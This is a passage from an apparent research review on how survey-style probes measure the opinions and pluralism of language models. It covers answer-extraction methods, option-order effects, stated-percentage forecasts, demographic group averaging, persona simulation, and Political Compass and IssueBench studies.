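No model followed the human pattern on all five changes, and some shifted in the opposite direction. Every model changed its answers in response to spelling errors. Llama 2 70B, a base model, was the most humanlike, but the errors still changed its answers to the questions for three of the five biases. Training with human feedback made the Llama 2 models less responsive to the changes that sway people and more responsive to the errors. In the 29 cases where the errors affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the feedback-trained version 23 times, and 81 percent larger on average.

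People who are unsure of their opinions are easier to sway with wording, but the models were no more likely to shift when their original answers were more divided. Models that matched human opinion well were also no more likely to react to question wording as people do. A researcher therefore can't infer from a good alignment score that a poll's wording affects the model and the public in the same way.

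### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The letter probabilities also describe only the first token of a reply that may run to several sentences. A chat model may begin with "Sure!" or a statement that it has no personal opinions. In those cases the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" are small, and the highest of them may have little to do with what the model goes on to write.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six chat models (three sizes of Llama 2 and three Mistral models). They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, and compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply.

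For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, the first-token answer disagreed with the written answer 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for the 70-billion version. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than Llama 2. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to 51 percent of the time, and an analysis of the first token would have assigned it opinions even when it refused to give any. Many mismatches remained when the model did choose an option.

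Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch somewhat for five of the six models, but giving it an example of the format usually increased it. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded "C" about 85 percent of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32 percent under the single-letter instruction. The written answers were much more evenly distributed. OpinionQA's own prompts include a similar template, but with "A/B/C" in place of a single letter. With that wording, the choices shifted toward "A" and "B".

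### Repairs and how well they work

#### Shuffling the options

Averaging over option orders removes the direct effect of order from the overall figures, and researchers can do it with any model that returns text. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier work and concludes that averaging is the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. But averaging can't create a preference where the model has none, as the base models' nearly uniform answers show. Researchers also need the results for each order to tell whether an averaged 50/50 split comes from a balanced model or from one that always picks the first option.

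#### Reading the written answer

Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on hand-labeled replies to extract the choice from each reply. It agreed with the human labels 99 percent of the time, while searching for a letter followed by a period was right only 55 percent of the time. The written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were shuffled. For the smallest Llama 2 model under the loosest instruction, the entropy of its answers over the ten option orders was 1.19 bits with the first-token method and 0.41 bits with the written replies. Some of that stability probably comes from refusals, since a model that always refuses gives the same answer in every order.

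*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used knowledge questions. In models whose first token and written answer disagreed more than half the time, the written answers were less biased toward particular letters than the first-token answers, even when those were statistically corrected for letter bias. Changing the option order still affected the written answers more than typos did. Reading the whole reply therefore fixes the mismatch but only reduces the order effect.

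#### Restricting what the model can write

Another approach uses software to block every output except the valid options. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from a model. The comparison covered ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and about 32 million simulated responses. The models were given descriptions of particular people and had to predict how those people had answered surveys in the United States and Germany.

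Forcing models to choose a valid option generally predicted individuals' answers better than using first-token probabilities. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, the researchers estimated a gain of more than 0.2 for the two German election surveys, which had nine or ten options, but only 0.02 to 0.03 for the two American ones. First-token methods also produced many unusable answers, especially with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply.

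Ahnert and colleagues tested stability by presenting the options with letters or as full text, and in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement between the four versions on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Forced valid choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
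| Free reply, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

For the larger models, forcing a choice worked almost as well as classifying a free reply and took much less computation. For the smallest models, no method gave stable answers. If the list has no option for declining, forcing a choice also records a refusal as an opinion, which these scores don't reflect. This is a minor problem when predicting how a voter answered, but a much bigger one when measuring what an assistant tells its users.

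Extra reasoning didn't consistently help the Qwen models match groups of people. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which simulated a consumer survey, more explicit prompts to reason steadily worsened the match with human answers.

### Stating the percentages outright

The method that best reproduces human opinion distributions also reveals the least about the opinions a model gives. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways for a model to express a distribution: the usual letter probabilities, a string of 30 letters written as though 30 members of a group had answered, and a stated percentage for each option.

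In the first test, the prompt told the model how likely a coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the odds in the prompt. Its 30-letter strings and the percentages it stated were much closer. So a poor result from letter probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks information about the population.

In the main experiment, the models answered on behalf of groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers, so lower is better.

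| Model | Letter probabilities | String of 30 letters | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

An even spread across the options would score 0.363, which is better than the letter probabilities scored. They put almost all the probability on one or two options. Flattening them afterwards lowered GPT-4's score to 0.273 but helped Llama 3 very little, leaving it at 0.469. The 30-letter strings are at a disadvantage because even 30 random draws from a group's answers would differ from the full distribution by about 0.115 on average.

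Meister and colleagues measure the difference between the last two columns, which they call the knowledge-to-simulation gap, by dividing the error of the 30-letter string by the error of the stated percentages and subtracting 1. The gap is 0.325 / 0.226 − 1, or about 44 percent, for Claude Opus and 9 percent for GPT-3.5. Crowd workers who guessed the percentages for the American groups had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 on the same questions. The researchers don't find GPT-4's lower error very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

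#### A forecast is different from an opinion

"What percentage of Republicans would choose A?" is a question of fact, and a model's answer can be correct without showing which option the model itself would favor. For example, a model could correctly state that 45 percent of residents oppose more car-free streets and still recommend them to everyone who asks. Its stated percentages would score well for distributional pluralism, even though its users would hear only one side.

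In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues found that stated percentages and letter probabilities often favor different answers. On the World Values Survey, three open models scored between 0.843 and 0.875 with stated percentages and between 0.765 and 0.804 with letter probabilities. When the researchers compared only the most popular answer, the two methods came about equally close to the human one. Stated percentages scored higher because their spread across the answers was closer to the human spread. Over three other datasets and six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the human answers had an average entropy of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is an even spread. The stated percentages averaged 0.85, which is slightly too flat, and the letter probabilities averaged 0.32, which is far too concentrated.

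The same gap appears outside surveys. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B where travelers go from one airport. Repeated runs gave almost no variety when the model had to name a single destination, even at a higher temperature, but it listed 34 or 35 places when it stated a whole distribution.

Liu and colleagues propose combining the two methods by taking a weighted average of the letter probabilities and the stated percentages. They set the weight so that the model's top choice usually remains the highest-scoring option. Agreement with that choice rises from 71.6 to 95.6 percent of questions, but the distance from human opinion grows from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia drops from second to tenth among the countries that OLMo-3.1-32B matches best. The average doesn't correspond to any answer the model would give a user.

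Another option is to correct the model's figures with real survey data. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared three methods across 15 models: stated percentages, five repeated answers, and five answers to paraphrased prompts. They then fitted a correction to known human answers and applied it to new questions. Alignment scores rose by 16.3 percent on average, and between one and ten example distributions were enough to help. For the strongest model in each of five families, the three methods averaged 80, 64 and 64 out of 100 before the correction, and all averaged about 85 afterwards. The correction is useful for estimating public opinion, but the corrected figures can't measure a model's pluralism, because the correction supplies some of the human distribution that the test is meant to detect.

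### Faults of the method and faults of the question

Many of the problems with survey probes come from reading letter probabilities, which can differ from the written reply, hide refusals and, in small models, strongly favor "A". Researchers who want to know what users see can avoid most of these problems by collecting full replies many times, shuffling the answer options and counting refusals separately. Asking the model to state percentages also avoids them, but measures something different.

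Careful extraction of the answer doesn't remove every fault, because a closed question still has to list its options in some order and on some scale. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, collected written answers from three small models to 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. Option order strongly affected all three models' answers, which generally matched the public's less well when "Refused" came first. Averages can conceal order effects. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), which used a test of social bias, keeping the options in one fixed order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between answering and choosing "unknown" when the options changed position.

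The type of scale also affects scores. Merzlyakova and colleagues turned each option into a statement, asked the models to rate their agreement with it, and converted the average ratings into shares. Mistral 7B matched the public best when it had to choose an option and worst when it rated statements. Gemma 3 12B did the reverse. Part of this difference comes from converting ratings into shares. If a model rates three statements at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the shares become 50/25/25, even if it would pick the first option every time. The models in this study were small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to format, but a ranking of models from a single format is weak evidence about which one is closest to the public.

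Also, no extraction method can recover a viewpoint that is missing from the list of options. If a model's free-form text supported closing streets to cars only on weekends, the model would still have to choose one of the three positions on the car-free question, and its score would reflect a position it doesn't otherwise express.

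## What is lost when opinions are averaged by demographic group

Survey probes usually compare a model with a whole population, with its demographic groups, or with both. If every respondent belongs to exactly one group, a simple formula connects the two levels. The population's opinion distribution is a weighted average, or mixture, of the groups' distributions:

P(answer) = Σ w_g × P(answer | group g)

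where w_g is the share of the population in group g. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani of a model that swaps the answers of two equal groups, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for the people and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50 for the model. The totals match exactly, although the model is off by 0.60 in each group.

Few real models would reverse two groups so neatly, but errors partly cancel whenever a model overstates support in one group and understates it in another. The distance for the total cannot exceed the weighted average of the groups' distances, and it can be far smaller. Small groups also have little effect on the total. If a model is off by 0.60 for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population and exactly right about everyone else, the total is off by only 0.03. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting group results beside the total. Averaging the groups'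 errors with equal weights gives small groups as much influence as large ones, and reporting the worst-matched group shows a failure that any average would dilute.

The formula doesn't work for overlapping groups. A 70-year-old Catholic woman belongs to at least three of the 60 groups in OpinionQA, so adding up all 60 would count her several times.

### Disagreement within a group

A group's average opinion is a poor guide to its members' opinions if they disagree with one another. Suppose a city has equal numbers of men and women, and 60 percent of the women but only 40 percent of the men want more car-free streets. The gender gap is 20 points, but gender accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in people's answers. Someone who guessed each resident's answer from their gender would be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

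Real surveys give similar figures. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used age, gender, education, income and left-right political placement to predict people's answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey. Within countries, the median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.21, or about 4 percent of the variance. For the most predictable question, how people felt about their household income, it was 0.47, or 22 percent. A Qwen model that simulated the respondents did much worse, with an average correlation of 0.027 and a negative correlation on the household income question.

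How well a description of a person predicts their answer depends on the question. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analyzed ten datasets in which people had judged whether texts were toxic, polite, ironic and so on. The available facts about the judges, mostly demographic, explained less than 11 percent of the variance in their judgments in every dataset. A similar analysis explained 72 percent of the variance in Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election, but it included people's attitudes and habits, so demographics alone would have explained less.

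Hu and Collier then had models of the Llama 2 generation answer election-survey questions as particular people described to them. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, captured 81 percent of the variance that a simple statistical model could explain. But persona prompting was of almost no use when the descriptions explained less than a tenth of the variance, because a persona can't supply information that the description lacks.

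When members of a group disagree, a model answering for that group should give differing answers, but models have generally failed to do this. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 Americans across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They then asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer the same questions in the role of a member of each group, 100 times for each group and question. The models' answers were less varied than the people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three.

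When the models wrote about what it is like to be non-binary, for example, they often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. The human participants didn't all use the same pronouns, and some wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its writing incoherent, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Some of the models' answers also sounded like an outsider's idea of the group. Wang and colleagues had asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. On questions about life in America and politics, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were often closer to these imitations than to what members of the group wrote. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds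 at the border. The researchers think this happens because online text seldom identifies its author's group, and text that does name a group is often written by someone outside it.

Newer models still understate how much people in the same group disagree. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three 2026 models simulate real respondents to American surveys, given each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The spread of answers within each party was 83 to 91 percent of the human spread for Qwen3.8-27B, 56 to 63 percent for Gemma 4, and 41 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol. The GPT-6.1-Sol figure comes from a single survey, and that model answered all of a person's questions at once while the others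 answered them separately. Even so, the figure gives no sign that stronger models have solved the problem.

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of retirement attitudes, simulated people described only by their demographics clustered on the most common answers. Adding some of the matching real person's other survey answers to each description made the simulated people more varied, although how much depended on the topic.

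### How one person's answers fit together

Suppose half of a city's residents support more car-free streets and half support higher parking fees. If these are the same people, half the city supports both policies. If the two opinions are unrelated, a quarter supports both, and if they are completely opposed, nobody does. The percentages on each question are the same in all three cases, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about which combinations of views people hold.

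*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026) examined such links with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT as ways of making the small model Phi-3-mini answer for a group. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of Phi-3-mini, each fine-tuned (trained further) on text from one group, drawn from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. Each version of the model answered every question 500 times.

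In a question-by-question comparison, fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to people's for all ten groups, and persona prompting did so for all except liberals. Fine-tuning gave the larger improvement for eight of the ten. Persona prompting often produced only a single answer to a question, while the fine-tuned versions' answers often varied more than those of the group's members.

To measure the links between questions, the researchers used the 175 questions with ordered answers. They averaged each group's answers to each question, then calculated the correlation across the ten groups between the averages for every pair of questions. They compared the model's correlations with those from the human data, and repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics. In the table, a pattern match of 1 means that the same pairs correlate in the model and in people, and the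 error is the typical difference between a model's correlation and the human one.

| | Pattern match, questions | Error, questions | Pattern match, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

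Fine-tuning had a slightly smaller error than persona prompting on single questions, but it was worse at reproducing the pattern between questions, and for topics it did not match the pattern at all. Both methods were very far from the human figure for this pattern. The researchers suggest that the separately trained versions may have diverged from each other, while persona prompting uses one model for all groups.

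These correlations describe ten group averages, not individual people. The model answered each question independently, so the study can't test whether a simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. The groups also overlap, and ten data points are few for estimating a correlation. The two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly, which shows that the survey measures these ten averages precisely, but other groups might produce a different pattern. Phi-3-mini is also far weaker than current models.

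Bang and colleagues simulated individuals and found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the simulated people as among real ones. Since Philip Converse's work in the 1960s, many political scientists have held that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is found mainly among those who follow politics closely. A simulated public made up of consistent partisans can match the national percentages and still leave out people such as strong Democrats who are skeptical of climate regulation.

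Higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened these correlations, but mostly by making the answers more random. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart changed sides 8.1 percent of the time, while people simulated by Qwen with these remedies changed sides 15 to 18 percent of the time. Bang and colleagues instead had each simulated person consistently disagree with their party on some issues, and on more issues if the person paid little attention to politics. When they compared methods at 90 percent of human consistency, theirs reproduced the human correlations best in all six tests with open models. It was still less accurate than a second sample of real people, and it must be calibrated with real survey results.

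A model trained on survey data one question at a time also misses how a person's answers relate to each other. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model on single answers and another on people's complete questionnaires. They then generated questionnaires with the second model and weighted them so that the totals matched the first model's predictions. For European countries that weren't in the training data, the weighted questionnaires and the single-question model had the same average Jensen-Shannon divergence on individual questions, 0.014. On sets of related questions taken together, the divergence was 0.009 for the weighted questionnaires and 0.039 for the single-question model.

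### Small samples when groups are crossed

Splitting people into finer groups to capture disagreement within a group soon leaves too few respondents in each to measure their opinions precisely. The smallest poll in OpinionQA has about 2,500 respondents. Two genders, four age bands, four levels of education and five religious categories make 160 combinations, which average 16 people each. If half of a combination's members truly support a policy, the margin of error with 16 respondents is about 25 percentage points either way, compared with 2 points for the whole poll.

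Noise on this scale also makes models look worse than they are. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gave the true 50/50 split would differ from a sample of 16 people by an average total variation distance of about 0.10. A researcher could easily mistake this for a failure to represent the group. Small human samples are a problem even when demographic categories are not crossed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees and calculated that 81 percent of their demographic comparisons had too few people to reliably detect a small difference.

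One remedy is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a small demographic combination toward the average of larger groups. This reduces noise but also removes some of what may be distinctive about the people in that combination. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state their pooling assumptions and report how many people are in each combination. They also recommend including questions that different groups answer almost identically, because a model that adds a difference there is producing a stereotype.

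### What groups are still good for

Demographic groups are still worth recording, despite these problems with treating a group's average as its members' opinion. Wu and Bodhwani defend demographic labels as "tools for defining and auditing a reference population". The European study of ten commercial models could report that Muslims had the lowest score of any social group only because the survey had recorded religion. Such comparisons need care, since a group can score well simply because its own answers are evenly spread.

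Free text usually lacks demographic information about its writers. Someone who compares a model with forum posts or book reviews may find that the model omits a viewpoint, but can't tell whether the people who hold it are mostly old, poor or religious. The comments in DOCKET are a partial exception because they can be sorted by source, such as unions or government bodies. Guessing writers' identities from their words would be a poor substitute, since people often write about groups they don't belong to.

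A group difference can also matter for fairness even when it predicts little about individuals' opinions. In the car-free example, gender explains only 4 percent of the variance in opinion. But a model that opposed new car-free streets in every conversation would agree with 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women.

### Building a population out of groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use groups to estimate public opinion while trying to preserve the disagreement inside them. Their method doesn't need any survey answers. For each question and country, it works as follows:

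1. A model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
2. The method forms every combination of these attributes and estimates its share of the population by multiplying public statistics. If half of a country is female and 20 percent is over 65, women over 65 get a share of 10 percent. A model then removes implausible combinations.
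3. A model writes a typical persona for each remaining group, followed by several different perspectives that people in the group might have on the question.
4. A model answers the survey question from each perspective. The method averages the resulting opinion distributions within each group, then across groups.

The researchers tested this on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions and 131 countries, using four fairly small open models. One comparison method names the country in the prompt. Another, Modular Pluralism, averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

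| Model | Country named in prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

These are reductions of 13 to 25 percent compared with Modular Pluralism, and 8 to 26 percent on a subset of questions about health and the environment. Training directly on survey answers worked better for Mistral 7B but worse for the other three models.

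Much of the gain comes from having several perspectives per group. On the full set of questions, reducing these to one hurt accuracy more than removing the demographic information. Wu and colleagues also used individual survey records to check accuracy within groups, which is the right way to test whether group errors cancel out in the country totals. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries, rising to 0.381 and 0.314 with one perspective per group. The improvement therefore does not come only from cancellation, although the country totals are still more accurate than the group estimates.

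The results in the table give every group equal weight, which contradicts the mixture formula. Weighting groups by their estimated population share was slightly worse, with a distance of 0.275 instead of 0.268 for Qwen2.5 7B. Groups with larger shares tended to have larger errors, so the population weights gave more influence to the worst estimates. The shares are also rough, because multiplying the statistics assumes that the attributes are unrelated. In a country where nearly all members of one ethnic group share a religion, this assigns large shares to groups that barely exist, and the method relies on a model to detect the error. The personas may still contain stereotypes, and the final distribution, like a stated percentage, is only a forecast of public opinion.

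### Describing people by their values

Another approach is to describe people by their values instead of their demographic groups. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a model some of a person's past answers and had it write a short description of the values behind them, such as a strong belief in individual liberty. A second model, trained for the task, used this profile to predict the person's other answers. The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person.

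Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70 percent of the useful information in the past answers on all four large datasets. The profiles were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, where party and ideology predict answers well. This fits Hu and Collier's contrast between votes and judgments about texts, and it means that demographic groups are least inadequate for the political questions that survey probes use most often.

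The researchers also sorted people into clusters that shared a profile. Sorting people into four clusters predicted OpinionQA answers better than grouping them by stated ideology. One large cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives, even though the profiles contained no demographic data. In a dataset of judgments about offensive chatbot conversations, the clusters mainly reflected how much offensive language people tolerate, and were spread almost evenly across demographic groups. Other projects cluster people by their votes on statements, which also doesn't require deciding in advance which groups matter.

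Profiles also have drawbacks. They require earlier answers from each person, and several sets of values could explain the same answers. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a cluster may predict answers well without corresponding to any real community, so researchers should check its label with the people in it. Inferring someone's values without asking also raises privacy concerns. Profiles alone can't show whether a model serves older or poorer people badly, so Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues still recommend collecting demographic data. In their tests, combining profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

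## The same questions answered by multiple choice and in free text

A survey question records which answer a model picks from a list, but the model might take a different side when it writes a blog post or replies to a politician. Several studies have tested this by giving the same models the same propositions in both multiple-choice and free-text form.

### Choosing and writing on the Political Compass Test

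In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire popular in research on political bias in language models. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice. The answers place a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

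To see what happens without that pressure, the researchers gave the propositions and options to ten models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A version of Mistral 7B picked a single option most often, 76 percent of the time. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so once in 248 attempts. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95 of them the model emphasized that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. In 63 the model argued both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. Covering both sides is close to what Overton pluralism requires, but it is an invalid answer under the test.

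Stronger instructions to pick an option worked on only some of the models. The prompts ranged from a plain request for the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 81 percent of the time under these prompts, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. Llama 2 followed the plain requests but not the warnings. A score for GPT-3.5 on this test therefore describes choices that the model almost never made without such instructions.

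To compare the formats, Röttger and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the models that had complied most often. In the multiple-choice format, they asked about each proposition in ten nearly identical ways, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". In the free-text format, they set ten tasks, such as writing a blog post or speaking on a podcast, and told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the stance of each text and matched human labels on at least 99 percent of a sample of 200. The figures in the table are numbers of propositions out of 62.

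| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed under one wording and disagreed under another, multiple choice | 23 | 14 |
| Agreed in one task and disagreed in another, free text | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |

Small differences in wording changed the models' answers in both formats. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten multiple-choice wordings, each model's position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Free-text answers were somewhat more stable, perhaps only because the models disagreed with most propositions in that format.

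All 42 reversals between formats went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. If the models had formed a separate opinion on each proposition, some reversals should have gone the other way. A general habit, such as agreeing with listed statements or arguing against them in essays, probably explains many of them. Even so, most reversals on the economic scale moved the models to the right, and most on the social scale moved them toward the libertarian end. Because every reversal was toward disagreement, the direction of these shifts depends partly on which political side the test's propositions are worded to favor.

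### Stances and the reasons behind them

In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, putting the same 62 propositions to six open models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral. They combined 21 personas, such as a person on the far left or an 81-year-old, with 20 instructions. This gave 420 prompts for each proposition and 156,240 responses in total. Under some instructions the model chose one of the four options and explained its choice, and under the others it wrote freely. Another model then classified the free text by stance, with 87 percent accuracy on hand-labeled examples.

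Without a persona, Llama 3 agreed with more propositions in the closed format and more often disagreed, refused or stayed neutral in the open format. Röttger and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction. When Llama 3 answered as a far-right person, the difference between the formats grew, and 90 percent of its free-text responses disagreed with the proposition. The difference was much smaller for left-leaning personas in all six models, which the researchers take as further evidence that the models lean left by default.

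The study also looked for what it calls tropes, which are justifications that recur across many responses in similar words. Wright and colleagues sorted about 70,000 free-text responses by whether they supported or opposed each proposition. They then split the responses into sentences and clustered the sentences by their embeddings, much as the study of book reviews does to find aspects. They dropped clusters that had fewer than ten sentences or contained more than half of the sentences on that side of the proposition. The sentence nearest the center of each remaining cluster became its label, and a language model removed labels that gave no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".

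This process produced 584 tropes, including that a just society gives everyone equal opportunities and that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances. Most tropes came from at least two models, and related models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, shared more of them. The filtering removed about 95 percent of the original sentences, so the method finds stock arguments and misses any reason that a model gives only occasionally.

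Personas with very different multiple-choice results often gave the same reasons in free text. On propositions about social values, far-left, mainstream and far-right personas shared 32 tropes. Wright and colleagues describe this as similar justifications despite different stances, where the stances are those the personas chose in multiple choice. Because the researchers separated supporting and opposing texts before clustering, a trope shared by far-left and far-right personas must come from texts on the same side of the proposition, apart from classification errors. The study therefore can't show whether a model uses the same reason both for and against a proposition, but it does show that multiple-choice answers can suggest more disagreement between personas than their written arguments contain.

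Counting stances and counting reasons can rank the same models differently on diversity. Suppose one model recommends more car-free streets in half its answers and opposes them in the other half, but talks only about the effect on shops. Another always recommends them, citing cleaner air in some answers and children's safety, less noise or shop revenue in others. The first model is more diverse in its stances, and the second in its reasons. A resident who opposes car-free streets because she needs to park near her door would find her position in the first model's answers, but neither model gives her reason.

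### A better questionnaire and more realistic requests

The Political Compass Test is a weak instrument even for people. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that there is little documentation of how its makers developed or tested it, and that it includes loaded statements and an irrelevant one about astrology. They added political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, for a total of 89 statements. Each statement also had a reworded version and a version that expressed the opposite political view. They gave all three versions to 11 models using ten prompts, repeated each combination three times, and collected 88,110 responses. One prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The other nine let the model write freely, and a classifier trained on 1,320 labeled responses identified the stance of each answer.

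Their measure subtracts the share of responses that disagree with one side's statements from the share that agree:

Bias toward a side = share agreeing − share disagreeing

Overall bias = (bias toward the right − bias toward the left) / 2

The overall score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agreed with every statement would score 1 for each side and 0 overall, so a tendency to agree can't make it look partisan. This matters because the reversals on the Political Compass Test all went in one direction.

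With this measure, no model leaned clearly right, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral were further left than their base models. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left and GPT-4 was close to the center. The Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look more biased than the World Values Survey questions did. Asking for a rating changed the scores much more than rewording a free-text prompt did, and in no consistent direction, so researchers can't correct for the format by subtracting a fixed amount. Rewording free-text prompts still made a large difference to base models. Llama 2 7B appeared moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt began "Please respond". To keep the labels accurate, the researchers dropped about a third of the responses because the classifier's confidence in them was low, which may have removed many of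 the more ambivalent ones.

People seldom ask a chatbot to state its opinion on a proposition, but they do ask it to write things. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They combined the issues with the requests in neutral, positive and negative versions to make about 2.5 million prompts. They used 1,000 of the requests to test eight models from 2024, and a language model rated each text on a scale from entirely positive to entirely negative. The study tests whether a model's stance persists across hundreds of different tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect of format because it has no multiple-choice version.

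When issues were worded neutrally, each model gave one kind of response at least half the time on more than 70 percent of them. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. That response was positive or negative on 111 of these and neutral or ambivalent on 69. This standard is lenient, since up to half of the texts on an issue could take another stance, but the results show that a model can be sensitive to wording and still have a clear overall tendency.

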